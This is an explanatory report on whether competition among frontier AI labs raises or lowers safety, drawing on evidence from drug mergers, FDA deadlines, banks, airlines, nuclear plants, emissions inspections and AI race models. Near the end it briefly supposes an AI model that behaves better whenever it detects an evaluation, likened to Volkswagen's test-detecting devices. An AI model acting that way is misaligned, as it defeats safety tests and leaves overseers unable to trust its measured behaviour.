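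AI also has many more first-time buyers than the processor market. Business spending on AI has grown very fast, while the processor model assumes that newcomers arrive at only 2.6 percent of the market each quarter. A lone frontier lab could grow for years by selling its existing AI model to new customers, so it would have less reason to keep improving than Intel would have had without AMD.

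## What does the pharmaceutical industry show?

Drug companies resemble frontier labs in several ways. They race each other for patents, spend heavily on research that usually fails, and often buy smaller firms for their projects. But a drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the evidence that it is safe and works, so the drug industry, unlike the chip industry, also provides some evidence about safety. Research has usually fallen after large drug mergers, and some companies seem to have bought competing projects to abandon them. Researchers still disagree about whether faster regulatory review has made medicines more dangerous.

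### The race to approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs in the United States. A company usually patents a compound early, tests it in the laboratory and in animals, and then runs trials in people in three phases, the last of which often enrols several thousand patients. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues, 2025) cites average costs of $25 million for the first phase and $255 million for the third, in 2013 dollars. Only about one in ten programmes that reach human trials ends in approval.

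A drug's patent runs during its clinical trials, so a company usually has only a few years of monopoly sales left at launch. Every month saved in development adds a month of sales at a high price. Rivals can't copy the patented compound, but they can patent a different one for the same disease, so losing the race is costly but doesn't shut a company out of the market.

### Killer acquisitions

In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission later argued that the purchase had removed an early threat to the monopoly.

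Such a purchase can be profitable even if the new drug is good. Suppose a company earns 100 from the only drug for a disease. A start-up is working on a rival drug that needs another 30 to finish and has a 50 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the start-up will earn 70 and the company's profit will fall to 40. The start-up expects to gain 0.5 × 70 − 30 = 5 from finishing the drug, so on its own it will go ahead. A company that owned both drugs would earn 120, only 20 more than it does now, so it would not spend 30 for a 50 percent chance of that gain. But closing the project removes a 50 percent chance of losing 60, which is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 to the company. Any purchase price between 5 and 30 therefore makes both firms better off, while patients lose the chance of a new drug.

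The company outbids everyone else for the project because of the efficiency effect, then drops it because of the replacement effect. It has less reason to do this when it already has rivals. If the company earned 30 and would still earn 25 after the new drug arrived, stopping the project would be worth only 2.5 to the company, less than the start-up would accept.

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for this pattern in about 16,000 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that targeted the same kind of condition, such as high blood pressure, by the same biological mechanism, such as blocking calcium channels. Nearly a quarter of acquired projects overlapped. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a project, so the study treated a lack of recorded progress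 as a sign that they had.

After adjustment for differences between projects, those acquired by a company with an overlapping product had a 13.4 percent chance of some development activity in a given year, 23.4 percent lower than the 17.5 percent chance for those acquired by other companies. The two groups had progressed at similar rates before the sale.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how many deals were killer acquisitions by assuming that overlapping purchases were either killings, with no further development, or ordinary purchases, with the usual 17.5 percent development rate. The observed rate then implies that 23.4 percent of overlapping purchases were killings. Since 22.7 percent of acquired projects overlapped, killings made up 0.234 × 0.227 = 5.3 percent of all acquisitions. The share rises to 7.4 percent if the comparison is with projects that nobody bought. These shares amount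 to about 46 to 63 deals a year.

They call these estimates conservative, partly because a buyer that knows the disease should be better at developing the project. But the calculation attributes the whole gap to a wish to suppress competition, and part of it may have other causes.

Two patterns do point to that motive. The gap is concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and is wider when the patent on the buyer's own drug has longer to run. Overlapping deals cluster just below the size at which firms must notify the antitrust authorities. Deals just under that threshold led to a product launch 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.1 percent just above it, and no such difference appeared around an invented, lower threshold.

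### Good reasons to drop a project

Cunningham and colleagues found that the gap was even larger when the target had only one drug, so it can't be explained by buyers of several projects continuing the best and dropping the rest. Buyers also don't seem to have wanted the technology or the staff, since their later drugs were no more similar chemically to the acquired ones, and only 22 percent of the target's inventors moved to the buyer. Overlapping buyers didn't pay less either, though they would have if they were buying failing projects cheaply.

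A harder objection is that a fifth drug working like four existing ones may benefit patients too little to justify the cost of its trials. The study acknowledges this possibility, but its model implies that companies have little reason to buy and close such projects in crowded markets.

The prospect of a sale can also encourage people to found start-ups. In the example, a founder who expects to sell for 20 has more reason to begin than one who expects to earn 5. This incentive exists only if the buyer shares some of its gain with the seller, and it may attract founders to near-copies of existing drugs, since those are the projects a buyer may gain from shutting down. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that preventing overlapping acquisitions would raise the number of projects that continue by 4.3 percent, or about 13 a year. That gain would disappear if roughly 4 percent fewer projects were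 started, so the overall effect on innovation is uncertain.

Al-Chanati and colleagues, who work for the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research, report a more favourable result. Acquired projects were more likely to reach the market than others, and a small firm's project did better when a large firm bought it than when another small firm did. A large buyer can pay for the final trials and has experience with the FDA. But buyers also choose projects that look promising, so it isn't clear from the comparison how much the purchase itself helped.

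Both studies may be right, because most acquired projects do not compete with the buyer's own drugs. A start-up without the money for late trials may need a large buyer, and problems arise mainly when that buyer already sells a competing drug.

Frontier AI labs probably have little motive at present to buy rivals in order to shut down their projects, since no lab has a monopoly to protect and models have a much shorter commercial life than patented drugs. The motive would grow if one lab moved well ahead. Such acquisitions would also be harder to detect than in pharmaceuticals, because AI researchers and their methods move easily between projects, and a lab that buys a start-up and closes its product may only want the team.

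### Research after large mergers

Studies of mergers between large drug companies are more consistent. *Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) examined 27 deals between 1988 and 2004. In the three years after a merger, patents fell by 10 to 20 percent and research spending by 5 to 10 percent, compared with similar firms that did not merge. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) studied 65 mergers between 1991 and 2007 and found larger falls of about 30 percent in patents and 20 percent in research spending.

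They also found that rivals outside the merger cut their research. According to Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*, rivals' patenting and spending fell by more than 20 percent within four years. Cutting duplicate work could explain a fall at the merged firm, but not at its competitors. The result also conflicts with the merger model of Federico, Langus and Valletti, in which the remaining rivals raise their effort. A merger may soften competition across the whole market, giving every firm less reason to invest in getting ahead of its rivals. Filson, Olfati and Radoniqi, in *Evaluating Mergers in the Presence of Dynamic Competition Using Impacts on Rivals*, found supporting evidence in share prices. The better rivals' shares did on news of a large drug merger, the lower the merged firm's R&D intensity was afterwards.

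Another explanation is that companies merge when they are running out of promising drugs, and their rivals, who work on the same diseases, run out at the same time. Comparing merged companies with similar ones reduces this problem but can't remove it, because outsiders don't know how promising a company's pipeline is.

*Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) traces part of the fall in patents to individual scientists, using the careers of inventors at drug companies from 1978 to 2015. An acquisition was associated with a rise of 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points in the chance that an inventor at the acquired firm stopped patenting, and a rise of 12.2 to 18.9 points in the chance of moving to another company. Those who stopped produced about two fewer patents each, a loss of more than 30 percent of what similar inventors went on to produce. Those who moved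 also produced about two fewer, and those who stayed produced nearly one fewer. Leading inventors were affected too, so the buyers were not just shedding their weakest staff.

However, output barely fell among inventors who stayed and began working with the buyer's scientists. A merger of two AI labs might therefore waste much of its potential if the research teams stayed apart or key people left. AI researchers can probably find a new lab more easily than specialists in one class of drugs can, which would reduce the loss to the field but not to the merged lab.

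### Parallel attempts and rivals' trial results

Losing variety after a merger is harmful in drug research because most attempts fail. If five companies each try an independent approach with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. If two of them merge and close one project, the chance falls to 34 percent. The loss is smaller when the projects rely on the same biological idea, because they tend to fail together.

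Companies learn from their rivals' trials. Suppose two companies are testing drugs that use the same mechanism. The mechanism has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, each drug has a 60 percent chance of success, and if it doesn't, both fail. A company earns 100 if only its drug succeeds and 60 if both do, and finishing its trials costs 20.

| News about the rival's trial | Chance that the company's own drug succeeds | Expected earnings before the cost of 20 |
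|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 22.8 |
| The rival fails | 17.1% | 17.1 |
| The rival succeeds | 60% | 36 |

When the rival's drug has the same mechanism and fails, the company should stop even though it would have the market to itself, because its own drug now looks much less likely to work. The company should continue if the rival succeeds, despite the competition. If the rival's drug had a different mechanism, its failure would be only weak evidence about the company's drug, and the company would have more reason to continue.

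AI labs learn about their rivals' successes more readily than their failures. A released model shows that a capability is possible, and other labs then pursue it. Labs seldom announce a failed training run, so several may spend money on the same mistake. If two labs merged, each would see the other's failed runs and could avoid repeating them.

### Faster review and drug safety

Clinical trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. The FDA relies on reports after approval to detect such effects. It can then add a "black-box" warning, its most serious, to the drug's label, and in the worst cases the drug leaves the market.

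In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide 90 percent of applications for the most important drugs within six months, and 90 percent of the rest within twelve (later ten). Average review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002, and about two-thirds of the fall was due to the new law, according to a study by Berndt and others.

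The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that the deadlines had made some decisions worse. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) showed that approvals piled up just before the deadline, but had not done so at the same point in the review before 1992. Drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. If 5 in 100 ordinary approvals later received a warning, about 15 in 100 of those near the deadline would.

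An earlier version of this work caused a public dispute in 2008. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the FDA's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among deadline approvals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carpenter admitted to missing a few warnings and said the FDA had missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected count, in which 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, respectively, so reclassifying a handful would change the result noticeably.

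Drugs that take the whole review period may be difficult cases that would have had more problems under any schedule. Carpenter and colleagues therefore compared deadline approvals with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar time before the deadlines existed, and the deadline approvals still had more problems. This makes haste a more plausible cause, though drugs and trials also changed over those years.

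Studies disagree on whether faster FDA reviews lead to more adverse drug reactions. Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, studied 310 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. According to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, she found that a review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more reports of serious reactions in the first two years, and 11 percent more deaths. She added that the benefits of earlier treatment must be weighed against this risk. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used similar reports for drugs launched between 1992 and 2002 and found no link between review time and serious reactions. They found more serious reactions to novel drugs and to drugs that had been sold abroad for less time before their US launch.

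These findings are compatible, because extra reviewers can shorten the average review without making it less thorough, while a deadline can still rush the last discussions of a difficult drug. Berndt and others found that the share of drugs withdrawn did not change after 1992, although Wolfe (2014) described a later study in which warnings and withdrawals had increased. Grabowski and Wang's result on sales abroad also suggests that being first carries a risk no review can remove, because nobody has yet used the product on a large scale. The first lab to release a new AI capability faces the same risk.

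These studies are about a regulator working in a hurry. None of them tests whether drugs become more dangerous when a company has more rivals, and rivalry is only one reason companies and patients press the regulator to move faster.

### A floor under testing

A regulator's minimum can stop competition from affecting how much safety testing a company does. Suppose a company would test a drug on 500 patients if it had many close rivals and on 1,000 if it had none. If the regulator requires 3,000, the company will test on 3,000 in either case. If the regulator requires only 700, the company will test on 700 with many rivals and 1,000 with none, so competition matters, but less than it would without the rule. Competition can still affect how quickly a drug company runs its trials, which diseases it works on, and how hard it looks for side effects after approval, when the FDA depends largely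 on voluntary reports from health workers.

Drug regulation reduces competition. Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that trial requirements and slow review protect established drug companies from newcomers, and that similar rules would do the same in AI. He thinks customers who can compare models would reward safer ones. His account of the drug industry is too bleak, since by the late 2010s start-ups were originating about 70 percent of the drugs in development in the United States. But he is right about the later stages, because few start-ups can pay for the final trials. Many sell to a large company instead, and some of those buyers have a competing drug to protect.

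Frontier labs work under much lighter rules than drug companies. California's SB 53, for example, requires them to disclose certain safety information but not to wait for a regulator's approval, so a lab still decides how long to test a model. Labs in close competition can therefore shorten testing as well as speed up research. Copying the FDA's process would not be simple, because a drug stays the same after approval while labs replace their models every few months. With a ten-month review, a model could be out of date before it was approved.

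## When does competition raise or lower spending on safety in other industries?

A drug company has to satisfy the FDA however many rivals it has. Firms in most other industries have more freedom to decide what they spend on safety, and competition affects that decision in different ways. Competition seems to have made banks take more risks and vehicle inspectors pass more dirty cars, but American nuclear reactors became no less safe after their new owners began selling electricity at market prices. The effect depends mainly on who suffers from an accident and how much of the loss the firm bears.

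### What customers can see and will pay for

A firm may spend money on safety because customers pay more for a safer product, because it has to pay for accidents, or because an accident would destroy profits it expects to earn later.

Suppose a safety feature costs $10 per customer and prevents $15 of harm on average. If the harm would fall on customers and they know it, they will pay up to $15 more for the safer product. A firm that adds the feature and raises its price by $12 earns $2 more on each sale, its customers are $3 better off, and rivals without the feature lose business. If the harm would fall on bystanders, or customers can't tell which products have the feature, nobody pays extra for it. A firm that adds it anyway must charge $10 more than its rivals or earn $10 less per sale. Close competition can make both choices unaffordable. A monopolist could afford the feature but would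 still need a reason to add it.

Competition pushes firms towards whatever customers want and can recognise. Even customers whose lives are at stake may be poor judges of safety. The economist Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality they offer. In theory, airlines would profit from offering different levels of safety, but he finds that market failures leave mainstream airlines with similar levels.

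### Accidents that cost more than the firm owns

Liability can give a firm a reason to protect bystanders, because a firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will weigh that harm like any other cost. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains why this incentive weakens when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has.

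In Shavell's model, a firm chooses a level of care that costs *x* and leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident. If an accident does harm *h*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A risk-neutral firm whose assets *y* are less than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The table gives an example in which an accident does $100 million of harm.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to a firm with $30 million | Expected cost to a firm with $60 million |
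|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Basic | $1 million | 4% | $5 million | $2.2 million | $3.4 million |
| Thorough | $3 million | 1% | $4 million | $3.3 million | $3.6 million |

Thorough care is best for society, but both firms choose basic care. A firm with assets of $100 million or more would choose thorough care, because its costs would be the same as society's.

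These figures are for strict liability, under which a firm is liable for every accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it is liable only if it took less than proper care. If courts define proper care as thorough care, a firm that takes it spends $3 million and owes nothing. That is less than $3.4 million, so the firm with $60 million now takes thorough care, while the firm with $30 million is still negligent. Shavell shows that negligence rules can generally induce proper care from firms with fewer assets than strict liability can. But the court has to know what proper care is, which is hard to determine for a new technology.

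Limited assets also encourage firms to start projects that they shouldn't. If a project is worth $3 million to the firm with $30 million, the firm will go ahead because it expects to lose only $2.2 million, even though society expects to lose $5 million. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

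Firms in this position have little reason to insure themselves. If the firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. A law could require insurance, which works well if insurers can check how careful a firm is. In the example, full cover would cost $4 million with basic care and $1 million with thorough care, so the firm would choose thorough care. If insurers can't check, the premium is the same whatever the firm does, and a fully insured firm has no reason to be careful.

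Shavell considers other remedies, including minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies that can control the firm, and direct safety regulation. Minimum asset requirements exclude some firms that would have paid their expected losses, and how well regulation works depends on how much the regulator knows.

Competition matters here because it reduces profits. A firm that earns less builds up fewer assets, so it has less to lose in court.

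### Future profits and bank failures

A firm can also lose future profits, an effect economists have studied most closely in banking. When US regulators close a failed bank, it loses its licence, called a charter, and the profits the charter would have brought. Under fixed-rate deposit insurance, a bank pays the same premium however risky its loans are, so its owners keep the gains when risky loans are repaid, while the insurer bears much of the loss when they default.

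Suppose safe loans would earn a bank $4 million. Risky loans would earn $20 million half of the time and otherwise ruin the bank, costing its owners the $5 million they have invested. If the bank ignores the future, the risky loans are worth an average of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = $7.5 million, so it makes them. If its charter is worth a further $10 million, a 50% chance of losing it lowers the value of the risky loans to $2.5 million, so the bank makes the safe loans. If competition cuts the charter's value below $7 million, the bank will make the risky loans again.

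Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this reasoning to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its fifty years but ran into major problems in the early 1980s. Keeley argued that competition had reduced the value of charters, and that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. He tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, measuring charter value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts. This ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and only partly recovered, according to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*. Inflation and interest rates were also unusually high in those years, so the timing alone does not prove that competition was responsible.

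Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, judged the evidence "mixed" and described how weaker competition can instead make banks' loans riskier. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and higher repayments can push borrowers into riskier projects. Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between a project that returns 120 for certain and one that returns 130 half of the time and nothing otherwise. If it has to repay 105, the safe project leaves it 15 and the risky one 12.5 on average. If it has to repay 115, the safe project leaves 5 and the risky one 7.5. The higher repayment gives the business a reason to choose the risky project, so the bank's loan becomes riskier even though the bank itself has not become more reckless.

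Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail. They studied about 2,500 US banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. The US data cover a single year, so other differences between local markets could explain that part of the result.

Work that better separates cause from effect tends to support Keeley. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) used changes in competition that the individual banks did not cause. Tougher competition made banks substantially riskier, cut their profits and charter values, and moved them into riskier lines of business.

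Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) studied nineteenth-century national banks, which needed twice as much capital to open in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew faster, but banks also took more risks and were more likely to default. This is probably the closest parallel in banking to the worry about AI, because competition both sped up growth and made the industry more dangerous.

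### Thin profits and airline accidents

An airline that is short of money can postpone maintenance, keep older aircraft or hire less experienced staff. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 to test whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, and the extra danger of flying abroad or in Alaska.

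A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The basic estimate was only borderline significant, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. It is therefore unlikely that the link arises only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

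Smaller airlines accounted for most of the effect. Among them, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer hazardous incidents (events short of an accident) from 1981 to 1986. Profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may supervise them more tightly.

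Strong competition and low profits are different things. Rose found no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated its airline industry in 1978. Her results suggest that competition is most dangerous when it leaves firms short of money and regulators watch those firms less closely.

BYU reports that its researcher Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were either much higher or much lower than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. If the finding is right, the firms to worry about are those that could still reach a profit target by cutting spending a little more, though Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to do so.

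### Nuclear plants that lose money when they stop

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied a more direct change in competition. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that earned market prices for their electricity. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that price-regulated utilities had kept.

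Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse and may have improved. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. The reactors were also producing much more electricity during this time. Davis and Wolfram found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

The likely reason is that a shutdown costs the owner money. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, each of which sells for $40 and costs $15 to make. The owner then loses $600,000 for every day the reactor is out of service, or $12.6 million before repairs if a safety problem closes the plant for three weeks. A utility whose regulator sets prices to cover its costs would lose less from the same problem.

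Hausman cautions that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and that limited liability keeps owners from bearing its full cost. The incentive also depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. An owner that expects to shut a plant soon has little future revenue to protect and might skip some repairs.

The improvement may also be smaller than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai's (2019) replication, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Neither the original analysis nor the replication supports the fear that competition would make the plants less safe.

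### Customers who want a lenient inspector

In New York State, private businesses, mostly repair shops, test whether cars meet emissions rules. The driver wants the car to pass, and most of the people who breathe the exhaust are not customers. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these facilities. Pass rates were higher with each additional nearby rival, up to the sixth. Facilities with more rivals were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Those customers matter to the shops because drivers often return to the same shop for repairs.

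Busier areas might simply have cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues used a difference in how the state tests cars. Vehicles built before 1996 have their exhaust measured at the tailpipe, and a mechanic can cheat by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car. Since 2004, the test for newer vehicles has read fault records from the car's computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which suggests cheating.

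New facilities, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were more lenient than established ones when competition was strong. The law often fixes the price of an inspection, so a new facility can't attract drivers with a discount. Facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

Other markets follow a similar pattern. Bennett and colleagues describe research by Becker and Milbourn, who found that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered a market where issuers pay for their own ratings. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. Volkswagen's cars contained devices that could detect laboratory tests and change how the cars ran.

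### Scientists who fear being second

A race to finish first can reduce quality even when nobody wants a worse product. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist deciding how long to work on a project. Working longer improves the research but increases the risk that someone else will publish first.

Suppose a paper is worth 60 after one month of work, 80 after two, 92 after three and 96 after four, and nothing if a rival publishes first. If the chance of losing the race is 5 percent in each month after the first, it is best to publish after three months. At 20 percent, it is best to publish after two, and at 30 percent after one. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists rush the most important work.

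Hill and Stein studied competition among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and place them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Every structure in the archive has objective quality scores. Projects that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, took less time and produced worse structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less weight on being first to publish, which suggests that rivalry was the cause. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

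Quality fell even though the archive makes it unusually easy to see, because so much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. This can happen even when the penalty for coming second is not severe. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention.

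### What the same conditions look like in an AI lab

The table sorts these cases by who bears the harm and how caution or carelessness affects the firm. It separates two kinds of AI risk because competition is likely to affect them differently.

| Case | Who bears most of the harm | Main commercial pressure | Effect of competition or low profits on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | People nearby, in a catastrophe | Unsafe plants stop earning | None or slightly positive |
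| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Accidents are costly, but so is maintenance | Negative, mainly at small airlines with low profits |
| Banks | The deposit insurer | Risky loans pay more until the bank fails | Mostly negative, but disputed |
| Vehicle inspection | The public | Strict inspectors lose customers | Negative |
| Structural biology | Later users of the research | Careful teams may finish second | Negative |
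| AI model that makes mistakes in a customer's work | The customer | Unreliable models lose sales | Probably positive |
| AI model that helps someone attack a third party | The public | Safeguards cost money and may annoy customers | Probably negative without liability or regulation |

In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) expect businesses and governments to be more cautious than consumers, who know less about the products and do not bear all of the harm. A lab that sells mainly to businesses should therefore have reason to prevent leaked data and wrong answers. But a company that buys an AI model to write software gains almost nothing from the model's refusal to help a stranger design a pathogen. Gertz and Kilcrease are also concerned about AI that labs use only internally, where outsiders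 see very little.

Some customers will want fewer safeguards, just as drivers want a lenient inspector. If one lab's model refuses a borderline request and another's agrees to it, the customer can switch within minutes. The New York evidence suggests that new labs with few customers would be the most tempted to relax their rules. If labs choose and pay the outside firms that test their models, adding more of these firms may also make the tests more lenient.

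Few if any firms could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, so liability can cover only part of the harm. A richer lab can be made to pay for more of it, and in this respect has a stronger incentive to be careful. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have parent companies with large assets, which strengthens that incentive if courts can make the parents pay. In a market with many small labs, each would have less money to pay damages. Insurers could help if they learned to judge a lab's precautions, but for now that is probably much harder than inspecting a building's sprinklers.

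A lab about to run out of money would resemble a bank with a worthless charter or a reactor about to close, because it would have little future profit to lose. Large fixed commitments, such as Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, make running out of money more likely. Most of a leading lab's value lies in profits it expects to make later, which should make it cautious if an accident would destroy them.

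Banks are an imperfect comparison because a bank already owns its charter, while a lab still has to win much of its future market. Suppose a lab will earn 100 if it wins, and another month of testing would cut the chance of a ruinous accident by 2 percentage points. If the delay would also cut its chance of winning by 5 points, testing adds 2 to its expected earnings and subtracts 5, so the lab releases the model now. If the lab has a long lead and the delay would cut its chance of winning by only 1 point, it tests. Doubling the prize doubles both the gain and the loss, so higher profits do not change the decision, but a longer lead does. On this reasoning, a leading lab has more reason to test when it is well ahead than when labs are closely matched, even if both markets are equally profitable.

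Higher prices could also have a side effect like the one Boyd and de Nicoló found in lending. If the leading labs faced less competition and charged more, some customers would move to cheaper open-weight models, whose developers can't control what users do with them.

When the nuclear regulator closes a plant over a safety problem, the owner loses revenue. A regulator that could stop a lab from selling a model until it fixed a problem would have a similar effect, even for dangers that customers do not care about. Disclosure rules, which make up most of California's SB 53, rely on customers, investors or courts to react. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend stronger disclosure, especially about internal use, along with clear liability rules, support for AI insurance, and government purchasing that rewards safer products.

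A minimum safety standard also needs a test that is hard to cheat. New York's inspectors were less lenient where the test was harder to manipulate, and Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests by detecting laboratory conditions. An AI model that behaved better whenever it detected an evaluation would defeat a safety test in the same way, and a lab under pressure from close rivals would have little commercial reason to look for the problem.

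## Do more labs make an AI race faster and more dangerous?

In most models of AI races, adding labs makes the race both faster and more dangerous. Each lab divides limited resources between getting ahead and avoiding a catastrophe, and another rival usually makes getting ahead more attractive. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, which depends on how dangerous AI is, how much the winner gains, and whether a new lab adds computing power or takes it from the others. In a few cases, another competitor makes the race safer.

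### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the early models of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its project succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

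If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, where *s* is the safety level. But the cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by cutting safety.

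If all teams know each other's capabilities, safety depends on the gap between the best two. The leader takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it, so it sets its safety level at the gap divided by *e*. With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and its project would then succeed less than 30 percent of the time. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to try. Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the best two, and the leader then takes more risk.

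The table applies the formulas to teams with the highest enmity, *e* = 1. When *µ* = 1, a team that drops all precautions can make up for any lack of capability. When *µ* = 10, capability mostly decides who wins.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 10 | Five teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
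| Teams know only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Teams know everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, but not when capability matters most and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### Knowing how close the rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, though it can be safer when enmity is low and skimping on safety gives a large advantage. This matters for frontier labs because they learn a lot about each other from released models and much less about systems still in development.

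Emery, Park and Trager (2022) questioned two of the assumptions behind this result in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One is that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. In their model, a lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and a race is more decisive when a small lead raises that chance by more. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, so in other races it is generally safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities.

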